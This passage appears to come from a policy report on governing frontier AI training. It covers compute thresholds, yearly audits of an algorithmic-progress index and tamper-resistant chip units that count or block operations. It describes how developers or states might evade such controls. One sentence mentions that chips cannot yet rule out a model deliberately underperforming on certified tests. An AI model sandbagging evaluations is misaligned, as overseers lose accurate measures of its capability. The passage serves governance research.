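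Such an institution would need a way to measure capability, but the call did not specify any thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders had endorsed the call, none of them from the United States, China, Britain or France. According to Karadeglija's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026), President Trump told the UN General Assembly the next day that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

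Canada has proposed a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. According to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, the board would evaluate models before release. Those evaluations could supply the performance data for an index, but the proposal does not cover training compute, which the index also needs. On 3 December, Canada's AI minister called the board urgent but would not confirm that governments will create it (Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026)).

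In October, about 400 scientists proposed a body with different tasks. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), it would set standards for containing AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a registry of serious incidents. The open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes is closer to what an index needs, because its signatories want the EU to verify developers' claims about compute as well as test results. They also support Canada's board but don't suggest giving it that task.

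The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first global assessment in July. It could review a method or compare published estimates, but it would need access to training records to calculate an index itself. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that governments will hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. They could propose a role for the panel there.

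### A yearly audit

The index body could publish its method each October, before it saw the year's data. The method would specify which models count, which tests to use, how to combine the scores and what to do when estimates disagree. It would also name the reference algorithms and the range of training compute, since progress can differ with scale. IOSCO's principles call for similar detail about financial benchmarks, so that users can understand how the administrator reaches a figure.

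The body would keep its test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to answer them. It would replace some questions each year and test both old and recent models on the new ones, to keep the scores comparable. It would therefore need lasting access to models from the base year. Developers often withdraw old models, so the law should require them to keep a working copy available for testing.

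In January, developers would submit both compute estimates for each large run, along with the relevant experiments. Auditors would inspect the records on the developers' premises or on secure computers, without taking away copies of the algorithms. They could also interview staff. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection among verification tools and cautions that self-reporting doesn't remove the need for outside checks.

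Auditors couldn't examine every run in detail. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if inspectors test one chip in every thousand, they have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch with 1,000 compromised chips. Likewise, if a developer falsified ten training runs and auditors checked a random tenth of all runs, they would have a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of finding at least one. But if the developer falsified only the run that set an efficiency record, the chance would be 10 per cent. Auditors should therefore check every run with a large effect on the index, and a random sample of the others.

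A second team would then calculate the index from the same records with its own software. If the results differed by more than a set amount, such as a factor of 1.5, the two teams would have to explain the difference before either figure took effect. Recalculating from the same records would not catch false data in them, so the second team should also run some of its own training experiments. Aarne and Petrie similarly think someone other than the manufacturer should test chips.

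The body would publish the result in March, with an uncertainty range and every figure it could release without exposing trade secrets. Its revision policy would require it to recalculate all progress since the base year each time. Developers would need notice of a correction that lowered the threshold, and a training run already under way could keep the threshold that applied when it began.

Developers or states could appeal within 30 days to experts who had not worked on the index. They could challenge errors in the data or departures from the published method, but not the method itself, which they could contest before the October deadline. The new threshold would stay in force during the appeal, since a developer could otherwise delay every reduction by appealing. If the appeal succeeded, the body would correct the figure and publish its reasons.

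### What secrecy leaves unchecked

Even a good audit would measure only the algorithms that developers had used in runs the auditors knew about. A company could save a better method for a later model, or describe it too vaguely for auditors to recognise its value. The EU's AI Act also generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, so a developer might argue that its records of unreleased experiments fall outside the Act.

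States can hide more than companies can, because a military laboratory could use its own chips and staff, leaving an international body with no records to sample. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for undeclared training by keeping a database of large clusters and requiring cloud companies to identify their biggest customers. These measures would make it harder to hide a run that needed tens of thousands of chips.

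Inspections would work less well against the advances that matter most to the index. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,000 H100s need about 29 days to perform 10^24 operations. With a secret method that was ten times as efficient, 100 chips could produce an equally capable model in the same time. The more a secret algorithm improved on public methods, the smaller the cluster it would need, and the harder that cluster would be for inspectors to find.

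## What changes when chips apply the number

An auditor normally examines a training run after it has finished, using the developer's records. A flexHEG, the proposed unit attached to an AI chip, would count operations during the run and could stop it at a limit. Officials would get much better compute figures, but someone would have to install each new threshold on thousands of chips, whose owners might prefer to keep the old one.

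Three linked reports from April 2025, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describe the idea most fully. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the overview. The other two cover the engineering and the use of flexHEGs in agreements between states.

### A secure unit beside the chip

A flexHEG consists of a guarantee processor and a sealed enclosure. The guarantee processor is a small computer that sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, where it can read the data and instructions going in and out. The enclosure surrounds both the processor and the chip. If someone breaks the seal, the unit erases the secret keys it uses to sign statements, and it can also disable the chip permanently. An earlier outline, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), described a "compliance processor" that instructions had to pass through before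 the main chip could load them.

The guarantee processor's software contains the rules and accepts new ones only if enough parties chosen in advance have approved them with digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. These parties could be the chip's owner, a regulator or a group of states. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each version of the software could expire after about three months, so that owners have to install the current one.

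The concept came from David "davidad" Dalrymple, one of the overview's authors, and his original vision went further. Chips would enforce a public set of rules on their own, without reporting to anyone, and no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. The rules would also restrict future rules, so that no later update could, for example, make chips send information to a government.

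Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions probably couldn't achieve this. To restrict future rules, engineers would have to define ideas such as "backdoor" in a formal language and enforce the definitions with a layer of software that nobody could ever change, even to fix a mistake. A chip can't detect malicious intent, and nobody can yet define a safe model precisely enough for a chip to check. Early devices would also need physical inspections, and inspectors need a list of owners and locations, which undermines the privacy Dalrymple wanted. The states that set the rules also might not agree to limit what rules they could set later.

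A restriction on a number is far simpler to check than a ban on backdoors. The unit needs only one division to check that an update doesn't cut the threshold by more than half. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests a suitable split of powers, in which replacing the whole software takes a supermajority but changing a parameter within a set range takes a smaller majority. The range would bind only the smaller majority, because the supermajority could rewrite it.

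### The hardware in December 2026

No chip on the market is publicly known to enforce a limit on training compute. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes detailed measurements of a chip's power use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) judged that cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model still "requires R&D", and found no prototype of a mechanism that would make training wait for signatories' approval. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each future chip, but this is only a design.

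American legislation is closer to requiring location checks. The Chip Security Act would have the Department of Commerce introduce location verification for advanced chips and study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* reported that the version introduced in 2025 allowed 180 days for this. In early December 2026, congressional leaders cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defence package, which had yet to pass, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. None of these accounts mentions a limit on training compute.

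Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add flexHEGs to all leading chip designs. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the transition would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034. Units added to existing servers could arrive sooner, perhaps within two to four years. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also predicts that older chips will run for years with few or no guarantees.

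A permanent number would be useless after such a long wait. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a threshold chosen in December 2026 to mark a fixed capability would be 58 times too high by the earlier date and about 5,900 times too high by the later one.

### What a chip can count

Counting the operations on one chip is fairly easy, but a large model trains on thousands of chips that exchange results. Petrie and Aarne's scheme gives each unit a log with a separate entry for every contributing chip. The operator first switches the chips off and on to clear their memory, and every count starts at zero. When a chip sends data, its unit attaches the log. The receiving unit adds any chips missing from its own log and, for each chip already listed, keeps the higher of the two counts.

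Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, the log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, so the total is 3,000. For a million chips, the log would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data such chips normally exchange.

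A unit could also record number formats. Under one of Petrie and Aarne's proposals, developers would declare each operation and its number format, and the unit would recompute a random sample to check these declarations. With that record, the unit could count operations under either the EU's definition or California's broader one.

The easiest way to evade the count is to bring in data from outside. A developer could train a model up to the limit, save it, and load it again as if it were ordinary data that took no operations to produce. Petrie and Aarne would delay the use of large amounts of outside data unless an auditor vouched for it. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, a developer who chained runs together would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27.

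Other gaps are harder to close. Petrie and colleagues note that a chip can't determine whether a network is a complete system or one of several that a developer will later combine. A limit on training also requires the unit to distinguish training from ordinary use by detecting the calculations that adjust a model's parameters. This is one of the checks that Petrie and Aarne say engineers still have to develop.

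### What has to come from outside

A count of operations doesn't show how capable the resulting model is. If a developer finds a method that reaches the same capability with half the compute, the chips record half as many operations. Measuring algorithmic progress requires comparing models from different developers and years, so the index for a formula meant to hold capability constant has to come from outside the chip.

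A flexHEG could run a test someone else wrote and certify the score without revealing the questions or the model. But it couldn't yet rule out deliberate underperformance, which Petrie and colleagues describe as a very difficult open problem.

The unit can check who signed an index but not whether the figure is right, so automatic enforcement depends entirely on the earlier audit of the index. Chips could make that audit easier by giving the index body certified counts of operations instead of developers' own totals. This would remove one of the main sources of error in estimates of algorithmic progress.

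Chips could help even more with a frontier-relative formula, because if nearly all large clusters had flexHEGs, their combined records could show the size of the largest run. Those records would not include runs on older chips, so the threshold would be too low if the largest run was one of these.

### Three ways to deliver a new number

Suppose five states control the rules, and a change needs four signatures. The simplest method is to sign a new threshold each time. Any two states can block a change, and any four can impose one on the fifth. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect major states to insist on a veto, so their basic version requires every approver to sign. Lowering the threshold would then have to wait until the state least worried about the risk agreed.

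If the approvers can't agree before the software expires, the chips lock. Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the old version, so that no single state could block an extension to extract concessions from the others. But with only three approvers, two could still do this to the third. As in treaty talks, the default favours one side. Locking helps states that want a low threshold, and an extension helps those that want a high one.

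If the chip applies a formula, the states only have to approve the formula once, and the chip then calculates each new threshold from a signed index. This moves power to whoever signs the index, who can force a reduction by publishing a high rate or prevent one by publishing nothing. If two of three independent teams had to sign, no single team could do either. The formula also has to specify what happens when no index arrives. Keeping the last threshold would reward anyone who delayed publication to avoid a reduction, so it seems better for the chip to keep lowering the threshold at the last published rate for up to a year.

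The states could also approve a schedule of dates and numbers that ends on a fixed date. A chip then needs only a reliable clock, and neither a late index nor a single state's objection can stop a scheduled change. But a schedule can't respond to a sudden algorithmic advance unless enough states agree to replace it, so it should probably last no more than a year or two.

| Method | Who can block a change | Who can force a change | If no update arrives |
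|---|---|---|---|
| New value signed each time | Any two of the five states | Any four | Chips lock, unless a majority extends the old value |
| Formula with a signed index | The index body, by not publishing | The index body, within the formula's limits | Whatever the formula specifies |
| Schedule with an expiry date | Nobody, unless four states replace it | Nobody, unless four states replace it | Steps continue until expiry, then a pre-set default applies |

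Raising the limit on a chip is easier than lowering it, because owners will willingly install a higher one. Aarne and Petrie describe a "ratchet" under which rules can only become more permissive, so nobody has to force owners to update. This would work for a frontier-relative formula but not for a capability-constant one, which lowers the limit as algorithms improve.

Chips will apply a lower limit only if their rules expire or their owners must renew a licence. In Petrie and Aarne's version, each licence specifies the oldest software version allowed, and a chip without a valid licence stops. Licences can arrive by any route, so the chips don't need an internet connection. With a three-month licence, an owner could keep the old limit for up to three months after a change. By then, the limit would be 1.3 times too high if algorithms improved threefold a year, or 1.6 times too high if they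 improved sixfold. That delay is tolerable for a routine reduction but could be serious in an emergency.

States could exploit the transition. Aarne and Petrie describe an approver that publicly signs a stricter version while secretly signing an extension of the old one for its own data centres. One possible remedy is to keep each state's signing key in a secure device that numbers every signature and won't produce two that conflict.

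### Chips that report and chips that block

A chip that only reports lets its owner run anything, and afterwards signs a statement such as "this model used less than 10^25 operations". Officials can compare the statement with whatever threshold applies, so the chip doesn't need to store the threshold. Owners can install updates voluntarily, because the statement includes the version of the rules it refers to. The chip's enclosure only has to show signs of tampering, whereas a chip that blocks computation needs an enclosure that disables the chip before anyone can remove the limit.

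A change in the threshold can still make an old certificate useless. If the threshold falls to 5×10^24, a certificate that a model's count was below 10^25 doesn't show whether the model is below the new threshold. The unit would have to keep its log so that it could issue a new certificate without revealing the exact count.

Reporting doesn't necessarily require special chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes separate devices that record timestamped digital fingerprints of all the data entering and leaving a cluster. The proposal is still conceptual, but its components are either well tested or quick to assemble from commercial hardware.

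Al Ramiah and colleagues favour chips that block runs above a limit, and compare this to withholding tax from wages before employees receive them. Blocking suits an outright ban but fits the European law poorly, because a developer may exceed 10^25 operations as long as it meets additional duties. Chips that stopped at that number would turn those duties into a prohibition. To avoid this, they would have to let the run continue once the developer had loaded a licence showing that it had notified the Commission.

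Aarne and Petrie expect agreements between rival states to be more stable if they rely on reporting rather than blocking. If one state stops providing statements, the others notice and can respond at once. Under a blocking agreement, a state that defeated the enclosures on its own chips would leave its rivals unable to unlock theirs quickly. No enclosure is certain to withstand a determined state.

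Petrie and colleagues also describe an intermediate option, the binding commitment. A chip's owner accepts a limit for a fixed term and can't remove it early, and others can verify this. Two rivals could take turns committing part of their chips, so neither had to commit everything first. They could also promise to renew each commitment well before it expired, which would give some warning if one decided to leave. Each renewal would be a chance to adopt a new number.

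### The cost of a wrong number

Suppose the right threshold is 10^25 operations, but a mistake in the index lowers it to 5×10^24. A developer plans a run of 8×10^24 on 16,384 H100s, which takes about 14 days at 40 per cent utilisation. If the threshold is only a legal one, training continues, but the developer has to file documents it shouldn't have needed. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer could also argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

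If the chips enforce the number, they stop on the ninth day. At $2 an hour for each chip, the idle cluster costs about $790,000 a day. Even if the developer is right about the mistake, an appeal doesn't restart the chips unless someone has the power to issue a temporary licence. The rules should at least let the chips save the model before they stop, so that the developer loses time rather than the whole run.

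The counting scheme makes such stops more likely because it includes every operation that could have influenced the result. Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be rare, and they note that developers may not want to reveal a secret method just to prove that a run was lawful.

A threshold that is too high instead allows prohibited runs. If the right number is 10^25 but the chips apply 3×10^25, a run of 2×10^25 finishes without interruption, and the developer can show a certificate that it stayed within the limit. Correcting the threshold afterward doesn't remove the model, which the developer may already have copied to other computers.

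When the index is uncertain, governments could set the blocking limit above the legal threshold. With a legal threshold of 10^25 and a blocking limit of 4×10^25, chips would report runs between the two and stop only larger ones. If the index had set the legal threshold three times too low, chips would still not stop a run that was below the correct threshold. But officials would have to catch violations in the gap themselves. The blocking limit would also have to fall with the legal threshold, or the gap would widen each year.

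### Runs already under way

A falling threshold will often change in the middle of a large training run. If a developer plans a run of 9×10^24 operations under a limit of 10^25, and the limit falls to 6×10^24 halfway through, chips that applied the new number immediately would stop a run that was lawful when it began.

The unit could instead record the limit in force when a run starts and keep applying it to that run. Developers would then have a reason to start many small runs just before each reduction and continue them for years. To prevent this, the old limit should apply only to runs that developers have declared in advance, and for no more than about six months. Governments might still want to stop a run if they discovered a serious danger, but that should require more signatures than a routine change.

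Lowering the limit also affects finished models. Each model keeps its operation count, so a model trained with 8×10^24 operations is over the limit once the limit falls to 6×10^24. If the chips applied only that limit, they would block any further training, including a small correction to make the model safer. They could instead apply a separate limit to additional training. MIRI's draft treaty has one, set at 10^23 operations for existing models. This separate limit would have to fall along with the main one.

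### An illustrative combined design

The following design combines a formula with signed approval. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from any of the flexHEG reports.

Five states agree on a threshold of 10^25 operations from January 2027. Every six months, a capability-constant formula gives a proposed new value, based on all measured progress since that date. The new value can't be more than twice or less than half the old one, and it must stay between a floor of 10^23 and a ceiling of 10^26. The index body publishes each proposal four months before it would take effect. The states have 60 days to object, and if two do, the old value stands.

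A limit of a factor of two every six months allows the threshold to fall at most fourfold a year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, each six-month step is a factor of about 1.7, so the design follows the formula exactly. If they improve sixfold a year, each step should be a factor of about 2.4, which exceeds the limit, so the design falls further behind the formula with each step.

| Date | Threshold at 3x progress | Threshold at 6x progress | Number needed at 6x | How far too high at 6x |
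|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 | Not at all |
| January 2028 | 3.3×10^24 | 2.5×10^24 | 1.7×10^24 | 1.5 times |
| January 2029 | 1.1×10^24 | 6.3×10^23 | 2.8×10^23 | 2.3 times |
| January 2030 | 3.7×10^23 | 1.6×10^23 | 4.6×10^22 | 3.4 times |

These are the errors on the day of each change. Just before the next change, the threshold is too high by a further factor of 1.7 at 3x, or 2.4 at 6x. The threshold reaches the floor in July 2031 at 3x and in July 2030 at 6x.

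The restrictions that cause the lag also protect against a bad index. If algorithms really improved threefold a year but the index showed sixteenfold, an unrestricted formula would make the threshold 152 times too low after three years. In this design it would be only 2.4 times too low, and the next step could restore the right number once the index body had corrected its estimate.

Sudden advances are a greater weakness. If a new method cut the required compute tenfold and ordinary progress continued at 3x, the design would need about eight years to catch up, but it would reach the floor long before then. The states would need a way to approve a larger step, perhaps by having all five sign new software.

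Objections have lasting effects too. If two states blocked the first reduction and progress was 3x, the threshold wouldn't return to its proper path until July 2029, two years after the blocked step. If they objected every time, the threshold would stay at 10^25. For a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe, the states might prefer that reductions take effect unless four of them object.

The chips would also need a way to tell whether any state had objected. A signature proves that a state approved, but Petrie and Aarne think that proving a state did not sign would probably require evidence from every device holding its key. The chips should therefore accept a new value only if four of the five states have signed it by the end of the 60 days. Otherwise, any three could extend the old value. If fewer than three signed the extension, the chips would work only in small clusters until the states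 agreed.

A state that didn't reply would then count as an objector, whether it opposed the change or had lost access to its key. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory among the questions designers still have to answer.
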